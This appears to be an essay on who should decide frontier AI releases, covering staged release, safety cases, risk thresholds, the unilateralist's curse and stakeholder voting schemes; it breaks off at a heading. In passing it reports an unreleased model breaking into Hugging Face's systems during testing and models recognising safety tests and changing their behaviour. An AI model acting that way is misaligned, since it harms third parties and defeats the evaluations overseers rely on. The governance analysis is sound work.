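# Stakeholder input and conflicts of interest in frontier AI release decisions

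## Release decisions and the people they affect

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When such a company has a new system, it must decide whether to let people outside the company use it, and if so, who, when and with what safeguards. Only a few companies make these release decisions, which affect many people who neither own shares in the companies nor buy from them.

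One could hold the companies to two standards: everyone affected by a release should have an equal say in it, and nobody who decides should stand to gain from the decision. Public health is the obvious comparison because its agencies and committees also weigh risks and benefits for whole populations, and many have written rules on public input and private interests. It helps to know what the companies decide before applying either standard.

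### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Until 2019, AI researchers rarely questioned whether to release their models. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, they customarily published a paper and put the code and trained model online with it, so that other scientists could check the result and build on it. A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it for other purposes.

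OpenAI broke with custom in February 2019 by withholding the largest version of GPT-2, a new language model that could turn a few lines of text into coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the concerns. OpenAI therefore released the model in four sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. They found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it, though OpenAI conceded that it could not see what state-backed groups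 were doing. The result is equally consistent with a staged release that worked and a model that was never very dangerous.

The decision to hold back GPT-2 was more complicated than the official account suggests. Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. In one, a senior member of OpenAI recalled using GPT-2 to generate false stories about Brexit and posting samples for colleagues, who were alarmed by the quality of the text. The same person said that holding the model back was also symbolic, a way to try out new habits before more capable systems made them urgent. A January 2019 Google blog post on a related method had also made OpenAI want to move first. Many outside researchers saw GPT-2 as one more small advance and the warnings as publicity. Some thought they could have helped study the risks if OpenAI had given them the model.

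The delay in releasing GPT-2 also depended on other people's restraint. A student in Munich who had replicated the model decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar one.

OpenAI's consultation was fairly open for its time. The company spoke with researchers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists against online abuse. But it chose whom to consult and which institutions got the model, and it kept the release decision for itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper about large general-purpose systems of this type, contains an early proposal for a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access instead of the developer. Without such a board, testers who owe their access to the developer may seem to risk losing it if they share unflattering results.

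### What a company can still take back

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, later described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Four situations matter most for frontier systems, and they differ mainly in how much the company can undo.

Before a model is released, the company's employees use it, often for months, while nobody outside has access. Because the company holds the only copy, it can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) traces the intrusion to internal cyber testing. Yet outsiders know less about internal use than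 about any other stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies have become more open about external releases over the years, while the rules for internal deployment remain obscure and may hardly exist at some companies.

In a restricted release, selected users get access before the general public or instead of it. They normally reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the company's servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting this way because the provider can update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption, and a flaw does less damage when few people can exploit it.

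With general access through its servers, the company keeps the same technical control at a much larger scale. It can watch for misuse, tighten a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, for example, the US government had public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 cut off. Withdrawal is more disruptive by then, though, because customers have built products on the model, and it doesn't remove what users have already made with it, such as malicious software or a drug candidate.

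Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, because people copy the files, run them on their own machines and can strip out the safeguards. A developer may therefore offer hosted access first and publish the weights later if experience gives it enough confidence, but this only works while the files stay secret. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as one of the gaps in regulation.

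### From test results to a decision

Companies differ in the details, but the published procedures share a sequence.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model, sets of test tasks, experts who try to draw out dangerous abilities | Scores, and a view on whether the model has crossed a preset threshold |
| Risk assessment | Test results, scenarios of how harm could come about, reports of past incidents | An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be |
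| Safeguards | The estimate and the intended form of release | Filters, monitoring and access limits, plus an estimate of the risk that remains |
| Recommendation | The remaining risk and the evidence for it | Advice to release, to add conditions or to wait |
| Final decision | The advice, and whatever else the decision-makers weigh | Release, a narrower release or delay, with a written justification |

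The steps in the middle of the table form a loop. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the added safeguards never reduce the risk enough, the developer should not release the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For cyberattacks it uses three tiers, the highest for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of the model than its testers did. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than by scores alone, and this leaves a good deal to the discretion of whoever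 is judging.

Such tiers are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Other industries use risk thresholds. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours, and UK nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern harm to society itself, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on them. They propose using a risk threshold to choose the capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also think that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that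 whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives the company an incentive to produce a low estimate.

The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable accident rate in aviation, but AI companies mostly write their own limits and can change them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company substantially changed that policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

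The evidence can reach decision-makers as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. Its illustrative objective is an annual probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it for flaws before it goes to the decision-makers. The approach is attractive because it treats the system as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

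Nobody can currently support a number like that for a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks that no one has thought of, so people may find a polished one more reassuring than they should. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how difficult it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

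When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards and only sometimes halts the release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability for the first time and would need stronger protections for release. OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

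### Stakeholders and conflicts of interest

Several groups have a stake in release decisions. Developers include both the company that builds the system and the executives and staff who work on it. Investors provide money and share in the profit. Customers pay for access and users operate the system. These are often different parties, as when a hospital buys a subscription that its doctors use. Third parties do none of these things but are still affected, like a patient whose doctor asked the model for advice. One person can belong to several groups, as an employee who owns shares does.

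The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was not for sale, so the company was affected as a third party rather than as a customer. Rules that take effect only at public release would have come too late to protect it.

Third parties can also benefit from a release. Scientists can use a model to help develop new medicines for patients who may never have used an AI system. Koessler and colleagues note that the same ability might help terrorists develop toxins. Third parties therefore don't all have the same interest in caution. Someone waiting for a treatment may reasonably want the model released this month, while someone who works at a plausible target for an attack may reasonably want it held until the safeguards are better.

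A stakeholder is anyone responsible for a decision or affected by it. Calling someone a stakeholder does not establish how much say they should have.

A vested interest is a stake in a decision going one way. A conflict of interest is narrower. It exists when a private interest could improperly influence a person's judgement about a duty, even if the person judges perfectly well. A patient waiting for a medicine has a vested interest but no conflict, because nobody has entrusted the patient with deciding on other people's behalf. An executive who owns shares and must judge whether a model is safe for the public has both.

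Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a strict conflict-of-interest test for outsiders who review the company's risk reports, but not for the executives who make release decisions. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, cannot have a financial interest in the company, or a family relationship, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone there.

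### Who decides, for a vaccine and for an AI system

A comparison between AI companies and a "public health body" has to specify the kind of body, because the term can mean three different things. In the United States, a new vaccine involves all three. An expert advisory committee, such as the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, votes on who should receive the vaccine; its members are outside experts, and government officials may accept or reject their advice. A product regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, examines the manufacturer's evidence and can refuse the licence needed to sell the vaccine. Operating agencies, such as state and city health departments, run clinics and respond to outbreaks. Rules on outside interests that suit a part-time committee of professors may be wrong for a regulator's permanent staff, and a duty to consult the public means something different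 for an agency during an epidemic.

Unlike a vaccine's manufacturer, which does not license its own product, a frontier developer builds the system, tests it, sets the limits and decides whether to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the "ultimate determination" under the company's policy, and in most cases the board and an outside trust learn of it afterwards. Governments have begun to override the companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from June 2026, describes the withdrawal of Fable and a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a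 small set of US companies, and complains that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Ordinarily, though, a few executives decide, and the third parties have no formal role.

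## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to the developer

The developers of a frontier model usually know more about it than anyone else because they trained and tested it. They can also tighten a safeguard within hours. If release were a purely technical decision, these advantages would be nearly enough reason to leave it to them.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders writes as someone who had a developer's inside knowledge and came to think it wasn't enough. He spent three years at OpenAI, on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than their creators, before he resigned. An early draft of the company's Preparedness Framework described systems that could endanger humanity but did not say whether OpenAI would release one. Saunders recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. He and several colleagues argued for a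 commitment not to release such a system unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made the commitment. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and the role of outsiders remained unclear.

### Saunders's principles for high-risk decisions

Saunders calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options could lead to disaster. His main example is Trinity, the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some scientists had feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt before the test. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence. He thinks a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high.

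Saunders first asks decision-makers to seek as broad and legitimate an authority as circumstances allow. The national legislature should know what is happening, people in other countries should ideally take part, and someone should try to find out what the public thinks. At a minimum, the process should include people without a conflict of interest. His concern is not only financial, since he also doubts that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong.

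Biology offers a precedent for that doubt. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes how researchers doing risky experiments on flu viruses responded to critics by relying on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods suited ordinary research, but nobody had designed them to handle a small chance of a pandemic. Release decisions therefore need developers' knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't make developers the right people to decide. Some of their advantage also comes from hiring and access. Saunders warns that if all the talent goes to the companies, nobody outside will be able to assess what they build.

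Saunders accepts that delay and the risk of leaking dangerous details are both reasons to stop consulting more people at some point. But he wants companies to justify secrecy with intelligence about a specific threat, and he points out that they can ask about hypothetical models long before they have them. Asking early works well for matters of principle, such as whether a company may ever release a model that can break into well-defended systems unaided, but less well for flaws that testers have only just found.

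In the discussion under *Principles for the AGI Race*, one commenter objected that organisations answerable to the general public tend to do public relations instead of speaking truthfully. Another wanted more emphasis on informing people than on giving them authority. Informing people is easier, but it helps only if they can act on what they learn.

Saunders's other main demand is that nobody impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The developer should write down a case that counts the costs to the rest of society, examines the benefits as rigorously as the risks, and goes to independent reviewers. He ranks the possible evidence of safety from best to worst:

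1. A mathematical proof that the harm is impossible, which nobody can produce for AI because nobody can specify the risks mathematically.
2. A theory of the technology solid enough to give precise estimates of risk, as in nuclear physics.
3. A safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a fix that rests on a deep understanding of the cause and prevents all similar problems.
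6. Tests that reveal a danger, followed by a patch for that specific behaviour.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", meaning guesswork after limited use of the system.

Saunders considers patching a specific behaviour unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because a developer who doesn't understand one problem can't know how many others remain. This objection also applies to current practice, since a company that adds filters after a model crosses a capability threshold usually leaves the dangerous ability in place. Clean test results are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

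Ideally, a safety case would show that the risk is acceptably low, however useful the system is. Saunders fears that nobody understands these systems well enough for that, so he falls back on weighing benefits against harms, with a margin for error. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a release, but benefits ten times as large might, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't off by a factor of ten.

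A commenter objected that the tenfold margin could stop the safer of two projects. If a US government project carried an 8% risk of AI takeover and a more reckless Chinese project carried a 50% risk, going ahead with the US project would replace the larger risk with the smaller one. But the larger risk is only about six times the smaller, so the rule would stop the US project. Someone who appears to be Saunders replied, dropping the tenfold margin for risks of this kind and instead suggesting something like 95% confidence that the decision does more good than harm, allowing for one's own bias.

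In the hypothetical, the estimates came from third parties who had access to both projects and no conflict of interest. The commenter had therefore already granted much of what Saunders was asking for.

### Good results and the authority to decide

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that there would be something to object to even if a developer got every release right. He defines power as one party's ability to shape another's prospects, options or beliefs, and he holds the powerful to three standards. They should pursue justified ends ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how"), and be the right people to decide ("who"). Good results meet only the "what" standard.

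Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphones could help identify people who had been near an infected person, and they seemed likely to work best alongside health authorities' human contact tracers. But combining the two could have created a central database of people's close contacts, which would have reduced their privacy. The apps could only work properly on most phones by using a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support the human tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance between privacy and health. He argues that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

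The example doesn't support giving everyone an equal say, since Lazar would have left the choice to officials rather than put it to a vote. But it does show why technical knowledge can't settle the matter. Apple and Google surely understood Bluetooth better than any health ministry, but that knowledge couldn't determine how much privacy a country should give up to slow an epidemic. Weighing faster medical research against a higher risk of cyberattacks in a release decision requires the same kind of judgement.

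Lazar argues that power matters more the greater its effect on each person, the more of their life it covers and the more people it reaches. Every business affects strangers, and ordinary businesses are not expected to have a democratic mandate, but frontier developers rank high on all three measures, as at least one of their leaders acknowledges. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions and called for regulation. In February 2026 he was still uneasy about power that had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

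A related argument appeals to freedom. Republicanism in political philosophy defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. A slave is therefore unfree even if a kind master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and concludes that its adoption already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. Third parties are arguably in a worse position, since users can at least close their accounts.

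Rost tests for non-domination by asking whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it in practice. He rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "failing", because the companies can revise them unilaterally and the people affected have no way to contest a release. By the same test, he rates US regulation of AI medical devices as "adequate" and the EU's AI Act as "strained". He stresses that these are one analyst's judgements. Part of his case is now out of date, because the US government acted against Fable soon after he wrote that no institution could compel a developer to withdraw a model. Still, a government's power to halt a release doesn't give affected people a right to contest one.

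Such a right could consist of advance notice, published reasons and an independent body able to reverse the decision, rather than a vote. A challenge to a hosted model might still succeed after release, but a challenge to published weights would come too late. The hearing for published weights would therefore have to take place beforehand, which would delay every release, including the harmless ones.

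### The unilateralist's curse

When there are several developers, leaving the decision to each of them can go wrong even if all are careful and none seeks private gain. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own estimate of the common good, the most optimistic one decides for all. The replication of GPT-2 had this structure. The student in Munich held his version back, but that made little difference once the group at Brown University had published theirs.

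Suppose that a release would be harmful, and that each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With five developers and an independent 10% error rate for each, the probability that at least one makes the harmful release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they followed a majority vote, the release would happen only if at least three of the five were wrong, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%.

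Requiring unanimity would protect even better against harmful releases, since all five developers would have to be wrong, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But if the release would be beneficial and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one vetoes it, which is enough to block it, is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

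All of this assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is generous because they may rely on similar tests and share blind spots. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, that they otherwise judge independently, and that each still has an error rate of 10%.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead (independent errors) | Beneficial release blocked (independent errors) | Harmful release goes ahead (errors shared half the time) | Beneficial release blocked (errors shared half the time) |
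|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 41% | 0.001% | 25% | 5% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 5% | 25% |

Correlated errors make unilateral action less dangerous, because five developers no longer amount to five separate chances of a mistake. They also remove most of the benefit of voting. If all errors are shared, every decision rule fails 10% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues expect majority voting to reduce bias only where individual biases are at least partly independent. Apart from fairness, then, a reason to involve outsiders is that a few people who reason from different evidence could add much more than a sixth company using the same tests.

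Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because anyone who thought the project a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability. They also imagine a case in which two of the three parties able to act favour an action, but almost all of the millions of people affected oppose it, and suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable. Even a vote among developers might breach competition law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies risk breaching antitrust rules merely by sharing safety information directly, and recommends an intermediary. An agreement among rivals about whose product may go on sale would presumably be riskier.

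Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse without voting or sharing secrets. Experienced auction bidders bid below their own estimates because the winner is often whoever overestimated most. Similarly, a developer can require a release to look clearly beneficial, not just slightly better than not releasing. In one version of the model, where estimates have a typical error of 1, the best threshold for estimated benefit is 0.54 with two parties and 1 with four. A developer could also predict how a vote would go and follow that result, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

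Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many people have done good by defying the majority, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere. That seems a fair warning against applying the rule to everything. But few of those people could have imposed an irreversible risk on a whole population, and successful rebels are easier to remember than people who did harm, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859.

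Armstrong offers a better way to tell the cases apart, which is to ask whether later checks would catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. The curse matters most where there are no such checks, which he thinks is typical of rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he put future AI in all three categories. Some checks now exist for models released through a company's own servers, but very few exist for published weights.

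### What delay costs

Waiting for more people to agree also withholds benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this argument to AI far beyond human ability, which might prevent many of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

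A gamble that meets this threshold raises average life expectancy, but that doesn't make it acceptable, and Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Once he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he often finds it better to wait, typically for less than ten years. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

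The argument is also weaker for ordinary releases. Postponing a somewhat better model by a month delays some useful research, but it does not postpone the end of ageing. Even where the argument holds, it does not support letting companies decide. People who are old or gravely ill have much more to gain from haste than healthy teenagers, and it is not obvious why an executive should choose between them.

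The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in development during a period of very rapid AI progress. A month's pause at the start lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins and turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the existing model is itself dangerous and pausing prolongs exposure to it. This is in some tension with Bostrom's advice to pause late, though the result can reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive. These numbers depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they count against assuming that waiting is always the cautious choice.

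### If a rival releases anyway

Developers often say that holding back achieves nothing if a competitor goes ahead. OpenAI's policy reflects this reasoning, since it allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because the company thinks its own victory is better than a rival's. He says a company that does this should write down when it would stop, check how close the rival really is, estimate how much worse the rival's victory would be, and seriously try negotiation.

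Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the claim more precise by comparing how long a restriction delays attackers and defenders. Well-funded attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, but many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, can't. In his baseline, attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. On those assumptions, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have one within a year, so the restriction would hold back defenders more.

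The prospect of a rival releasing a similar model does not make release the better choice. Amateur criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so a public release would give them nearly the full benefit. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The argument that a rival will release anyway is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which rival, how soon, and who would otherwise have to wait.

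Giving defenders early access is a middle course. In simulations for *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), this was the most common choice at every step between successive models, in 80% to 95% of runs. The figure was highest for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially released only to selected users. Commey adds that the head start is useful only if defenders finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the developer alone chooses the defenders, it also keeps most of its power.

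Competition between developers is an argument against leaving the decision to them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between developers. In the cases it calibrates, total risk rises as more developers join. Audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but they don't slow anyone down, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. A rule that applied to every developer would address this, and some in the industry want one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race can safely go. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

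Falling slightly behind may also harm companies less than they fear. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it still released GPT-6 Astra the following month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest argument for moving quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

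### The gap between the company and the public

Delaying a model's public release does not slow its use inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that delay can make matters worse because the company may use its newest model to help build the next one while outsiders study and prepare for a much weaker one. A longer delay widens this gap and gives more power to the few people who have access. If a model with harmful goals helps to design its successors, checking those successors just before public release may be too late.

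The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February 2026 and had still not released to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks an early release would have been better, but acknowledges that public access makes near-term misuse easier and helps other companies speed up their own AI research. The author considers the second effect plausibly the biggest drawback. The author advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

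This is a strong objection to leaving all scrutiny until public release, but it gives little reason to reject outside scrutiny itself. If a stakeholder panel had first met to discuss the launch of Mythos, the company's staff would already have been using the model for months.

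## What equal stakeholder input can mean

A stakeholder panel would also need members and a rule for combining their views. An "equal say" could mean that everyone affected has the same opportunity to be heard, everyone's interests count equally, everyone has one vote, or each person's influence is proportional to how much the decision affects them. These readings can lead to opposite decisions about the same release.

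### Four readings, one release

Suppose a release would affect only 112 people. It would make work slightly easier for 100 of them, a benefit of 1 unit each, and expose the other 12 to a serious risk of fraud, a harm of 10 units each. Suppose also that everyone votes for whatever is best for them.

| Reading | Who takes part | What the procedure produces | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity to be heard | All 112 may comment, and the developer decides | A record of comments | Whatever the developer prefers |
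| Equal consideration of interests | Independent assessors estimate the effects on all 112 | Benefits of 100 against costs of 120 | No release |
| Equal votes | All 112 vote | 100 votes to 12 | Release |
| Influence in proportion to effect | All 112 vote, with a weight of 1 or 10 | 100 in favour, 120 against | No release |

Most public consultations offer an equal opportunity to be heard. The European Union used one to write a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI. The AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. Independent chairs wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. A consultation costs little to run and can turn up facts that the drafters didn't know. But a large company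 can assign a team of lawyers to its response, while someone with two jobs may never hear about the consultation. The decision-maker also doesn't have to act on any of the responses.

Under equal consideration of interests, assessors estimate what the release would do to each group and give a benefit or harm the same weight whoever receives it. None of the people affected has to take part. Saunders's written case, which has to count the harms to the rest of society, is a step in this direction. Equal consideration can cover infants, people not yet born and people who have never heard of the model, none of whom can comment or vote. It also gives the assessors a lot of power. If they put the harm from the fraud risk at 8 units per person instead of 10, the total falls to 96 and the release goes ahead. The 12 people might know that 8 is too low, but the assessors would have to ask them to find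 out.

With equal votes, the 12 are heavily outvoted. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a majority can overlook a threat even to an interest everyone shares. Everyone wants to be free from harassment, but people who rarely experience it may not recognise a new form of it. Voting also requires a list of voters, and for a model available worldwide the list would include almost everyone. In practice, people would probably get an equal chance of being chosen by lot for a citizens' jury instead of a vote. A jury of 12 drawn from the 112 people would include nobody at risk of fraud about 24% of the time.

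Weighting the votes by what each person stands to gain or lose reverses the result again. If the weights are accurate, this always gives the same answer as equal consideration, because both methods add up the same gains and losses. People speak for themselves, but somebody has to set the weights, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Investors could say, with some justification, that a release affects them enormously. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who will be most affected. Hugging Face had no particular reason to demand extra influence over OpenAI's internal tests before an OpenAI model broke into its systems.

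Quadratic voting is meant to avoid the problem by letting people show how strongly they feel. Everyone gets the same number of tokens to spend across many questions, and casting *v* votes on one question takes *v*² tokens, so ten votes take 100. If each of the 12 spends 100 tokens on the release and each of the 100 spends one, the 12 win by 120 votes to 100. But if each of the 100 spends four tokens, they get two votes apiece and win by 200 to 120. Cohen and Suzor make the general point that weighting votes by intensity does not restrain a majority that also feels strongly.

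Three of the four readings seem to me compatible because they suit different tasks. Anyone should be able to submit evidence, the written case for a release should count everyone's interests equally, and a developer should put the most effort into finding the people with the most to lose. The fourth reading, equal votes, is much harder to justify for a decision like this, and harder still when the votes belong to groups.

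### A release panel with five votes

A developer could set up a panel to approve its releases by majority vote, with one vote each for the developer, its investors, its business customers, its users and the public. Even with equal votes, the three parties with a commercial interest (the developer, its investors and its business customers) could approve a release without the support of users or the public.

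If the other four members voted independently and were each equally likely to vote either way, the public's vote would decide the outcome in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, or 37.5% of the time. If the three commercial members always vote together, neither the public's vote nor the users' vote ever decides the outcome. Even if only the developer and its investors vote together, their joint vote decides the outcome 75% of the time, and the public's vote decides it 25% of the time.

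The commercial members won't always agree. A bank that buys a model has good reason to worry about faults in it, and some investors would prefer a delay to a lawsuit. But when the commercial members do agree, the result depends on who chose the members.

| Who gets a vote | Commercial votes | Other votes | Result if the commercial members favour release and the others oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
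| Developer; investors; business customers; users; public | 3 | 2 | Release |
| Developer and investors jointly; business customers; users; public | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Developer and investors jointly; business customers; users; public; likely targets of cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | No release |

Each list gives every member an equal vote, and each can be defended. The developer and its investors could share a seat because they both want the company to succeed, or have one each because they differ over how long to wait for a profit.

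Equality between groups is also very different from equality between people. If the company has 1,000 investors and the public numbers 300 million, each investor has 300,000 times the voting weight of a member of the public. The groups also overlap, since many users work for the business customers and all users belong to the public. Somebody also has to choose the person who votes for the public, and if the developer does, it may in effect have four votes.

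Organisations that write voluntary standards for industry face the same difficulty. Oxfam, Transparency International and dozens of other campaign groups support *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about corporate climate standards. They want standards bodies to publish precise definitions of their stakeholder categories and to distinguish at least between the companies that a standard will govern, civil society, affected communities and independent experts. They warn that broad categories can otherwise hide how much weight commercial interests have. They also want non-industry members to be chosen without industry involvement and to answer to the people they represent.

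The signatories have an interest in these rules, which would strengthen groups like them. A campaign group may also have few members and no better claim than a company to speak for the public. But the signatories' advice about categories applies directly to the imaginary panel. A fairer version would keep the combined commercial vote below half and let outside groups choose their own representatives. Requiring all five members to agree would also protect the public, but any one member could then block a beneficial release.

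### What AI companies have tried

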